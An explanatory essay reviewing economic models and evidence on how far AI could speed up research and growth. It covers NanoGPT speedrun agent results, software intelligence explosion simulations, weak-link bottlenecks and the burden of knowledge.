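Suppose agents can make only half of the discoveries available in a field, but can make those at a quarter of what they would cost with people. A laboratory that wants the most discoveries for its money starts with agents and uses them until they have made two thirds of the discoveries within their reach. So few of these are then left that a dollar spent on people, who can make any of the remaining discoveries, yields just as many, and the laboratory goes back to hiring people. By that point its agents have made a third of all the discoveries, for about two thirds of what it would have cost to have people make the same number.

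From there, progress continues at the old human pace. People still remove the same percentage of the remaining apples for each dollar, so the agents put the laboratory ahead without making its researchers any faster. The idea production function can't represent this, because it describes technology with a single number, A, and treats AI labour as more of the same research effort. In the apple-picking model, an agent may match a week of a professional's work, but running it twice doesn't produce two weeks' worth.

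Each new generation of AI can solve slightly harder problems, which brings another jump in progress. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly says that AI has solved the easiest of the many problems Paul Erdős left unsolved, and that the next big advance in the models may bring a few more within reach. Cunningham and Shetty note that if companies release new models often enough, a series of separate jumps may look like smooth progress.

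Much of their evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut it by 21% and is now used to train much larger models. Two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty examine saved about 1% each by applying standard programming techniques.

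METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, used the same contest to measure how quickly the returns to agents diminish. It started six AI models from the March 2026 record and allowed up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR re-ran their solutions. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of those gains.

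From interviews with contestants, METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. On that basis, GPT-5.5 kept up with people to about $2,300 of spending and Opus 4.8 to about $3,300, after which people were better value. These crossing points are uncertain because they depend on the labour estimate. If a 1% improvement takes people only $1,000 of labour, Opus 4.8 falls behind after $120. The small size of the total gain is a firmer result, since it doesn't depend on what people cost. However, the starting record already contained some improvements by AI, which may have used up some of the easier gains.

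Human researchers' returns barely diminished. The labour needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so β was close to zero over that doubling of speed. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. This limited evidence fits better with agents running out of improvements they can find before people do than with each advance making the next one harder for everyone.

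Newer models have since done better. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports 153 autonomous runs on a version of the contest that covers only the optimizer, the part of training that adjusts the model. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, its successor Opus 5 closed 54%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Progress that plateaus with one generation of AI may therefore resume with the next.

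The size of the burst also varies widely between fields. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public records of discoveries up to August 2026. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 security flaws in a little over seven months, compared with 6 in all of 2025. In mathematics, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which can hardly be called an easy problem. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. The Stockfish chess program, for example, kept gaining strength at about its usual rate.

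This is what we would expect if some fields have many more easy discoveries than others. Alternatively, companies may simply have spent more on finding security flaws, and AI laboratories may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

In a second version of the model, Cunningham and Shetty let the robot grow taller by eating the apples, so that better algorithms produce more capable AI. Robots can then keep improving without human help only if

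k × f(h) > 1

where f(h) is the density of apples at the height the robot has reached and k is how much taller each apple makes it. A robot might grow quickly through a crowded part of the tree and then stop at a bare stretch, until people have picked enough of the higher apples to lift it across. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept. Nobody knows where the bare stretches are, or whether there are any.

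### When software nears its limits

Some people who expect an explosion also expect it to end in a plateau. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate such an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts with an AI company that has replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The number of chips stays fixed from then on, so all further progress must come from software.

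Three parameters largely determine what follows. The first is how much software progress speeds up on the day AI takes over the research. The second, r, determines whether progress then gets faster or slower. The third is how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) software can improve before it reaches a ceiling.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
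| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far below the 900-fold increase in cognitive labour, because researchers get in one another's way and still have to share the same chips for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls as software improves. Each doubling of software efficiency lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. Acceleration ends much earlier, when r drops below one. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude away, this happens after a sixth of the doublings. Software is then about 70 times as efficient as at the start and still more than nine orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

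With median values throughout, the feedback loop therefore adds surprisingly little speed. The pace of progress peaks less than a third above its level just after the takeover. Most of the burst comes from the initial jump, and the loop mainly keeps the pace from falling afterwards.

When r starts at 0.6 instead of 1.2, the median eightfold speed-up brings about three years' worth of software progress in the first year, measured at the recent rate of one doubling every three months. By the end of that year, a doubling again takes nearly three months, and later ones take longer. With r at 1.2, the first year brings eight or nine years' worth, and progress at the end of it is still several times the recent rate.

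Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values from their ranges. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They attribute half of total AI progress to software and half to additional chips, so three years of total progress in one year means six years of software progress.

Davidson and Houlden trust this broad picture more than any of the numbers, which they describe as partly guesswork. The simulation is too cautious in holding the stock of chips fixed, since companies would probably keep buying more. On the other hand, earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements before the simulation begins. When they model this gradual run-up by starting further from the ceiling and with a higher r, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about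 30%. The way r falls is also an assumption. It could stay high until software is close to the ceiling, or drop early because further progress needs experiments too large for the available chips.

### How far away the ceiling is

A plateau may be much less reassuring than it sounds if it is far above today's technology. Davidson and Houlden estimate its height by comparing AI with the human brain, which performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations. Matching the brain's efficiency would then cut the calculations needed by about four orders of magnitude, or between two and six given the uncertainty.

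The brain itself is probably far from the limit. People learn from far less data than their brains could absorb, and they spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research. Brain cells also send signals fairly slowly across physical distances. Davidson and Houlden estimate that there is room for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement, though they consider this their least certain input. A total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would far exceed any recorded gain in AI training efficiency.

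Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much software and hardware could improve before reaching physical limits. Better software might raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. More energy-efficient chips could add about 6 before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Making more chips could add another 5 with the solar energy available on Earth. The note acknowledges that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before anyone reaches these limits.

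A distant ceiling therefore doesn't guarantee a long acceleration. A thousandfold increase in effective compute, about three years of progress at recent rates, would use up only three of those orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to consider what six years of progress might bring. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top human expert, could end up with 30 million. Each would think four times as fast as before and be considerably more capable than any human researcher. Progress might then slow to its old pace or below, but the company would still have the 30 million AI systems.

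## The case for a gradual rise held back by tasks AI cannot do

Even thirty million AI researchers would have to wait for a clinical trial to finish. If developing a drug takes five years of thinking, such as choosing a target and designing the molecule, and five years of testing on patients, AI that did the thinking instantly would only halve the total time.

People who expect a gradual rise think most research and most of the economy work like this. They accept that AI may become extraordinarily good at many tasks, but they think the remaining tasks are weak links, so progress can speed up only as fast as AI takes them over.

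The idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. As food gets cheaper, people spend more of their income on things that are hard to produce more efficiently, including many services. Aghion and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that growth may depend on whatever is essential yet hard to improve. In their model, growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly all the work, and this dependence can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

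### The limit on research with unlimited AI

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is one, they keep spending the same share of their budget on each. When σ is below one, the cheaper input takes up a shrinking share of the budget. When σ is zero, they need the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

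Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses σ to work out how far AI could speed up research. He is an economist at Northwestern University who wrote the earlier paper with Philippe Aghion and Stanford's Charles Jones. His model treats research as a large number of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, which combine into research effort:

R = [∫ x(j)^((σ−1)/σ) dj]^(σ/(σ−1))

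Here x(j) is the amount of work done on task j. A laboratory with a fixed budget D divides its money among the tasks to get as much research as it can. The result is R = D/P, where P is the cost of one unit of research:

P = [∫ c(j)^(1−σ) dj]^(1/(1−σ))

and c(j) is the cost of one unit of task j. Suppose every task costs 1 at first, so that P is also 1. AI then becomes infinitely productive at a share γ of the tasks, which makes them free. If σ is below one, these tasks drop out of the integral, and P falls to (1 − γ)^(1/(1−σ)). Research effort therefore rises by a factor of

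(1 − γ)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI does for free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

With σ at 0.5, the fourfold gain from automating half the tasks comes from two doublings. The laboratory no longer pays for the automated half, so it can spend twice as much on the rest, which doubles research. Unlimited work on the automated tasks also partly makes up for the limited work on the others, which doubles research again. In the drug example, extra money could not shorten the trial, so even instant thinking only doubled the speed.

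Most of the gain comes well before AI is infinitely productive. If AI makes half the tasks ten times cheaper, research goes 2.3 times as fast, and if it makes them a hundred times cheaper, 3.3 times as fast. In the second case, the automated half takes only 9% of the budget, so making it cheaper still saves very little.

Davidson and colleagues find surprisingly low thresholds for explosive growth in their network of research fields, but they assume a σ of one. Low values of σ make those thresholds less credible. With σ at 0.5, making 20% of chip research a million times cheaper would multiply research effort by only about 1.6, instead of 16.

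The best direct evidence on σ in research comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates imply that σ is below one in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study covered only human teams, and AI might combine with human researchers differently.

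Past gains in computing provide a rougher test. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take Benjamin Jones his whole life to invert by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced millions of times faster. If σ were one or more, such a large improvement in an important task should have transformed the field. This inference depends on a guess about how much of economics consists of such calculations.

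### Full and nearly full automation

Even at 99% automation, the remaining tasks impose a limit, though possibly a very high one, and only full automation removes it. How strongly research responds to better AI helps explain why the last 1% matters so much.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. For research, Benjamin Jones finds that if machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by s%, where s is the share of research spending that goes on machines. In the United States and other rich countries, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, so the gain is at most about a third of 1%. When σ is below one, s also falls as the machines improve.

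This weakens the feedback loop. When AI did all the research into its own software, progress accelerated if r was above one. When people still do some of it, a 1% improvement in the software raises research effort by only s%, so progress accelerates only if

s × r > 1

If software research has an r of 2 and a σ of 0.5, and AI does 90% of the tasks, s starts at 0.9 and progress accelerates. As AI gets cheaper, more of the budget goes to the people doing the other 10%. Once AI is 81 times as productive as at the start, s has fallen to 0.5 and acceleration stops. If AI does 99% of the tasks, acceleration lasts until AI is about 9,800 times as productive. If AI does all the tasks, s stays at 1 and acceleration continues as long as r remains above 1.

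The feedback loop therefore eventually slows down if there is any necessary task that AI can never do, whatever the value of r, while a fully automated loop need not. The calculation assumes that AI never takes over the remaining tasks, and critics reply that continued automation would keep raising the limit.

Full automation won't speed up research greatly if the machines are mediocre. In one of Benjamin Jones's examples, machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending. If machines with the same average productivity took over the other half, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. Full automation matters mainly because it lets every later improvement in the machines speed up all of research.

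### Smarter AI and broader AI

Benjamin Jones uses his model to compare AI that gets better at its present tasks with AI that takes over new ones. He sets σ at 0.5 and the machines' share of research spending at a third. If all the machines now used in research became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which better AI does not improve. If AI accounts for half of the third and only AI becomes infinitely productive, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

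Having machines take over human tasks makes a much larger difference. The table shows the greatest possible speed-up when machines are infinitely productive at the tasks they do.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60% of them, machines also need to become about a hundred times as productive as they are now, while at 80% about ten times is enough. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of researchers' tasks had to be done outside a computer.

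The share of research that consists of thinking varies between fields. In pure mathematics and software design it is nearly all of the work, and Benjamin Jones accepts that a superintelligent AI could multiply progress there enormously. He expects much less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step of drug design vastly faster, but designing a drug involves many other steps.

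These figures all describe the short run, before the extra progress has made further research harder. A positive β then brings growth back down, as it does after any one-off jump in research effort. The long-run gain depends on β, so it can differ greatly between two fields with identical weak links. After a fourfold jump, with λ = 1, technology in the American economy as a whole (β = 3.1) would end up about 1.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and chip density (β = 0.2) about a thousand times as high.

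The economy faces what Benjamin Jones calls a double bottleneck, in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy. Similarly, a cure for cancer would save many lives, but people would still die of heart disease and dementia, so a large increase in lifespan needs progress on many diseases.

He still thinks AI could make a large difference. At 1.8% a year, roughly his figure for productivity growth since the Industrial Revolution, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years. If AI raised growth to 2.6%, they would rise about 50-fold. That increase in growth is far below the tenfold acceleration he requires for "transformative" AI, but over a lifetime or two it would still change the world enormously.

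### How slowly the whole economy might accelerate

AI will probably take over more tasks each year, so a forecast needs an estimate of how quickly. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) base their forecast on the history of automation in the United States.

They first estimated how much of the economy's work machines had already taken over. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines began to do each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

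Jones and Tonetti then set σ at 0.3. A review of many studies estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (machines and buildings) at about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits for σ, because companies can also respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks, which makes labour and capital look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

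Spending on computers also points to a low σ. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are used almost everywhere. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected when σ is below one.

With these figures, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But if machines had improved just as fast without taking over any new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The machines' old tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further would hardly have mattered. Growth came mostly from moving more tasks from people to machines, which improved faster.

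Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If it became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same, output would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by 19% with σ at 0.3, by 50% with σ at 0.5, and to more than three times its original level with σ at 0.75. These gains are smaller than those for research because people don't move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which makes the exponent σ/(1−σ) instead of 1/(1−σ).

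The full simulation lets automation continue. Better technology makes machines cheaper than people at more tasks, which raises output, which pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Jones and Tonetti combine all of this into a single number, Φ, which plays the part that r played for software. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. If it is below one, income per person eventually grows at

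g = n × Φ/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year.

Two scenarios start in 2020. In the first, machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
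| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long run, if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |
| Long run, if some tasks always need people | about 0.5% a year | about 0.5% a year |

In the first scenario, growth takes more than fifty years to rise by half a percentage point. Average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Whether AI can eventually do every task makes an enormous difference in the long run, but little difference for the first 75 years, because people still do enough of the work to hold growth down in either case.

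The second scenario does explode, after about forty years. A simplified, single-equation version of the model with the same Φ and starting growth rate would reach infinity in 23 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow explosion to the time needed to automate the last weak links. The scenario begins in 2020 with growth at twice its historical rate, so the date of the explosion is not a forecast.

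The exact numbers are sensitive to assumptions. Jones and Tonetti warned in a January 2026 draft that ChatGPT's estimates of past automation were the weakest part of their results. Their estimate of the income gain by 2060 was 19% in that draft, compared with 13% in March. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones raised projected growth in the fast scenario to 13% by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about the same work, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then because they think automation will come sooner.

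The long-run result of the slow scenario is even less certain, because Φ is so close to one. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for it:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/G

where h is the 0.5% a year by which people improve at their tasks, x is the 1.7% of human tasks automated each year, and G is total economic growth of 3%. If ChatGPT overestimated past automation by a factor of two, Φ would be below 0.6 and long-run growth would be only about 1.3% a year. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ would be about 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. Even then, the simplified equation puts the explosion more than 150 years away if growth starts at 2%. The slow start is a firmer result than what eventually follows it, as long as automation begins at roughly its historical pace.

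American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones thinks these inventions may have kept growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find, and that AI might do the same for a few more decades. He also thinks growth could rise above 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He considers an outcome between these two the most likely, with the large gains arriving over decades.

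Charles Jones disclosed that he would become a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, while on leave from Stanford, and that the company approached him after the article was in proof. *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, identifies his new workplace as The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The connection is relevant to his later work, but it came too late to have shaped the article or the drafts with Tonetti.

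### When the weak link is physical

In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu describe a related limit that would remain even if AI did all the thinking. They divide the economy into cognitive and physical work instead of into tasks for machines and tasks for people. Production needs both kinds of work, and they expect AI to increase the supply of cognitive work much faster than the supply of physical work can grow.

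Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely intelligent brain, who could predict the path of every ball but would still miss some because arms move only so fast. More intelligence always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before, which Kording calls saturation. In research, AI can read everything ever written about a disease, but someone still has to give a new treatment to patients and wait for the results.

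When σ is below one, output levels off if physical capacity is fixed. If physical capacity grows, output can keep growing, but eventually only at about the same rate. Suppose the number of laboratories, machines and trial patients doubles every twenty years. In the long run, the pace of research that needs them would also double about every twenty years, even if the supply of cognitive labour doubled every six months.

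Full automation requires more in some fields than in others. An AI system that could do everything a scientist does at a desk would remove every bottleneck in some fields, but in medicine most of the wait for physical work and treatment tests would remain. Removing that limit would take robots, factories and faster ways of testing treatments.

One of Kording's readers objects that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots useful for far more physical work, and the supply of physical work would no longer grow slowly. The objection is much stronger for tasks such as handling test tubes than for trials that must follow patients for years. Kording says the outcome depends on how easily virtual services can replace physical goods and in-person services, which economists could measure but have not yet.

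## The case that AI changes how hard research is

In every calculation so far, AI adds to research effort, R, while research difficulty, β, stays at the value inferred from past research. This treats difficulty as a fact about nature, like the depth of an oil field, that AI does not change even though it makes research cheaper.

It's reasonable to start by assuming that the difficulty of research doesn't depend on who does it. A transistor can't be smaller than an atom, whoever designs it, and a toxic drug is just as toxic if a machine proposed it. The assumption also lets forecasters estimate β from twentieth-century data and apply it to the twenty-first century.

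However, the American figure of 3.1 comes from research by people, who need decades of education and can master only a small part of what others have discovered. If these limits cause some of the difficulty, it may rise more slowly for machines, or for people who work with them.

### Three links between AI labour and difficulty

The simplest link is that more labour uses up the easy ideas sooner, so research gets harder sooner even if β never changes.

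Cheap AI labour is also a product of research, so progress can raise the effort that goes into further progress. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, model this with two kinds of knowledge, each of which makes research on the other more productive. General technology, A, and AI technology, A_AI, grow at the rates

g = (A_AI R₁)^λ A^(−β)

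g_AI = (A R₂)^λ A_AI^(−β_AI)

where R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of human researchers in the two fields. With λ at 0.8, β at 3.1, β_AI at 0.4 and both research forces growing by 1% a year, general technology eventually grows by 1.6% a year and AI by 5.2%. If neither field helped the other, the same parameters would give only 0.26% and 2%.

Growth in this model settles down only if β × β_AI is larger than λ². The product is 1.24 and λ² is 0.64. Almeida and colleagues conclude that an economic explosion would require an unlikely combination of parameters. But they base β_AI on chip research, for which Charles Jones reports a β of 0.2. If β_AI is 0.2, the product falls to 0.62, just below λ², and growth accelerates without limit.

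The remaining possibility is that AI changes β itself. This would differ from adding researchers because β determines the economy's long-run growth rate.

### More research or easier research

Making every researcher ten times as productive has the same effect as hiring ten times as many. Technology ends up 2.1 times as high, and growth returns to its old rate.

If AI instead halves β from 3.1 to 1.55 and leaves today's pace of research unchanged, long-run growth, λn/β, doubles. It eventually rises from 1% to 2% a year if the research force grows by 3.1% a year, and from 0.32% to 0.65% if the research force grows by 1%.

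The table compares the two changes, assuming λ = 1 and a research force that otherwise grows by 3.1% a year. It shows the level of technology relative to an economy where neither change happens.

| Years after the change | Growth, researchers ten times as productive | Technology, researchers ten times as productive | Growth, β halved | Technology, β halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
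| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5 | 1.2% | 1.01 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.1 | 1.9% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 1.0% | 2.1 | 2.0% | 4.7 |

Halving β has almost no effect on technology for a decade, and takes more than a century to raise it as much as making researchers more productive does. After that, halving β leads by a growing margin. Someone looking only at the first few years of data could easily miss a change in β, or mistake a burst of extra research effort for one.

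The two changes also reinforce each other. With β at 1.55, a tenfold rise in effort multiplies technology by 4.4 instead of 2.1. The return to research, r, doubles to about 0.65. This strengthens any feedback loop, but r is still below one, the break-even value for research that AI does on a fixed stock of chips.

Almeida and colleagues also let β fall as AI improves. In a separate model, they assume that AI helps researchers find and combine earlier discoveries, so that

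β = 1 − ln(c + A_AI/A)

where c is a constant. If AI technology pulls far enough ahead of general technology for the term in brackets to reach about 2.7, β drops to zero and a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

But easier research also speeds up general technology, so it becomes harder for AI to stay ahead. In the simulations, the ratio of the two stops rising, and growth overshoots before falling back. These results suggest that a fall in β may limit itself, but the formula linking β to AI is an assumption, and no data show that β depends on AI in this way.

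### The burden of knowledge

There is better evidence on why AI might lower β at all. Inventors have to learn what others already know before they can add to it, and Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that this takes more work as knowledge accumulates.

People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves them fewer years to invent things. They can also specialise more narrowly and work in teams. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, for example, came up with the architecture of the first microprocessor but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

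Jones finds both responses in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely each decade to switch fields between patents. Longer education should have made inventors broader if the amount to learn had stayed the same, so the fact that they became narrower suggests there was more to learn.

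Surprisingly, inventors in nearly every field get their first patent at about 29, even though drug patents average 2.9 inventors and amusement device patents only 1.4. Jones explains this by career choice. People avoid fields that require a lot of learning unless those fields are less crowded or offer better opportunities, so the rewards even out. As a result, people invest about the same amount in education in every field, and they master a smaller part of the fields with more to learn.

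His model splits β into two parts. In simplified notation,

β = β_ideas + k(d − l)

β_ideas measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas for someone who already knows the field. The rest is the burden of knowledge. When technology advances by 1%, the knowledge behind an invention grows by d% and the amount each inventor learns grows by l%. If d is larger than l, each inventor covers a shrinking part of the field, and k is how strongly this reduces their output. With d at 2 and both l and k at 1, the burden adds 1 to β.

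AI could reduce this second part without making nature any simpler, but nobody knows how much of the 3.1 it accounts for. Jones says the burden could explain the whole pattern of rising difficulty or could add to a real shortage of ideas. To halve β by this route alone, AI would have to offset at least 1.55 of the burden's share, which is possible only if the burden makes up at least half of the total.

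AI systems that do research themselves could avoid much of the burden, because every copy of a trained model has the same knowledge. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that forecasts may therefore underestimate AI when they treat it as a substitute for a human researcher. The post also finds that AI papers had more authors and references in 2023 than in the 1980s, as one would expect if the burden were growing. That evidence is fairly weak because, as one reader objects, academic customs about collaboration and citation have also changed.

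People can also use knowledge they haven't learned. *against the burden of knowledge*, another forum post, gives the example of a software entrepreneur who buys a laptop and never has to study chip design. The post argues that tools like this keep the burden from slowing research much. It adds that new theories can make old knowledge unnecessary. Before Copernicus, improving on Ptolemy's model of the heavens took a lifetime of study, but astronomers who put the Sun at the centre could skip most of that study.

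These are good reasons to doubt that the burden must always grow, but they don't explain why teams have kept getting larger. The post attributes this to the decline of academic institutions, which fits the patent data poorly because Jones found the same trend in corporate and government research. He also allowed for exceptions like Copernicus and for faster ways of passing on knowledge, although he thought human physiology probably limited how fast knowledge could be passed on. AI may get around that limit.

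However, AI would lower β only if it kept adding to what researchers can master as knowledge grows. A one-off doubling of what each researcher can master would raise their productivity once, but the growing stock of knowledge would then begin to narrow their expertise again, and β would be unchanged.

### Combining distant ideas

Many inventions combine ideas from distant fields. Edison got the idea for an electric lighting network by combining his light bulb with the way cities distributed gas. When the Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures, astronomers sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later used to detect disease early. An AI system that has absorbed the literature of every field might find many more such connections than specialists can.

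Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model research as a partnership in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people use the result to create new ideas. People who receive too little knowledge have few ideas to work with, and people who receive too much can't take it in. Their productivity therefore rises and then falls with x, the amount of knowledge that reaches them:

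x = N/A_AI

where N is the stock of knowledge. Better AI filters that stock more heavily.

In the long run, x stays constant, so AI has to improve as fast as knowledge accumulates. If AI improves by m% a year and each 1% rise in technology adds ν% to knowledge, the economy grows by m/ν% a year. With ν = 1 and AI improving by 2% a year, growth is 2% a year without any population growth. In this model, AI could offset the burden permanently, but only if it never stops improving. If it did stop, knowledge would accumulate until researchers could do very little with it, and growth would fade.

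Faster AI progress always raises long-run growth in this model, but it doesn't always make research easier. When very little knowledge reaches researchers, or more than they can handle, faster AI progress makes each of them more productive. Mi and colleagues call the range in between the "AI trap", where AI discards so much useful material that each researcher becomes less productive and a larger share of people has to work in research.

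Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves that engineers developed for space shuttle runways and later used on highways to stop cars from skidding. An AI tool for road builders might have discarded spacecraft research as irrelevant. The trap is a theoretical possibility, and they don't estimate whether any real field is in it. They also assume that only people can do the creative step, which is doubtful now that AI has helped settle the Jacobian conjecture.

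Competition may discourage companies from using AI to combine more distant ideas. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), by Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, each company chooses how different the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. AI makes them relatively easier, but it also helps rivals replace the company's product sooner. A distant discovery also gives those rivals more new opportunities than a modest one does.

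In the main simulation, companies pursue increasingly distant discoveries until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then begin to move back towards safer combinations. Growth keeps rising because discoveries come more often. In a second simulation, distant discoveries are more valuable but create more opportunities for rivals, who can also enter more easily. Companies then begin to move back when AI does about 25% of the tasks, and beyond about 70%, further automation slows growth. If distant discoveries created no extra opportunities for rivals, companies would never move back.

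The model doesn't include any tendency for ideas to get harder to find, so it can't show how AI affects β. It does suggest that companies may not fully use AI's ability to connect distant fields. Bazzichi and colleagues find that society would usually gain if companies took on more distant combinations, and that longer protection for inventors might encourage this.

Evidence from science so far is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' study of papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference in output, since productive scientists may adopt AI sooner. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite Hill and Stein's finding that AlphaFold led to more basic research on proteins whose structure was previously unknown.

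Narrower research could cancel the benefit of a lower β. If AI leads many scientists to the same topics, they duplicate more of each other's work and λ falls. If λ and β both halved, r and long-run growth would stay the same.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find at all

The argument so far is based on Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that research has become less productive. A 2025 essay in the online magazine Asterisk argues instead that researchers are as inventive as ever but the economy has become worse at using what they invent.

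Bloom and colleagues infer the output of research from its eventual effects, such as productivity growth or crop yields. This makes it hard to tell a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. If plant breeders developed better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

The essay relies mainly on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked census records of American companies to their patents. The average company's patents per dollar of research spending rose 50% after 1977. The figures vary too much to establish a real increase, but they show no sign of the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues' results would suggest.

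To test whether companies are just patenting more trivial inventions, Fort and colleagues counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The top 5% on this measure include the telephone and the typewriter. Companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

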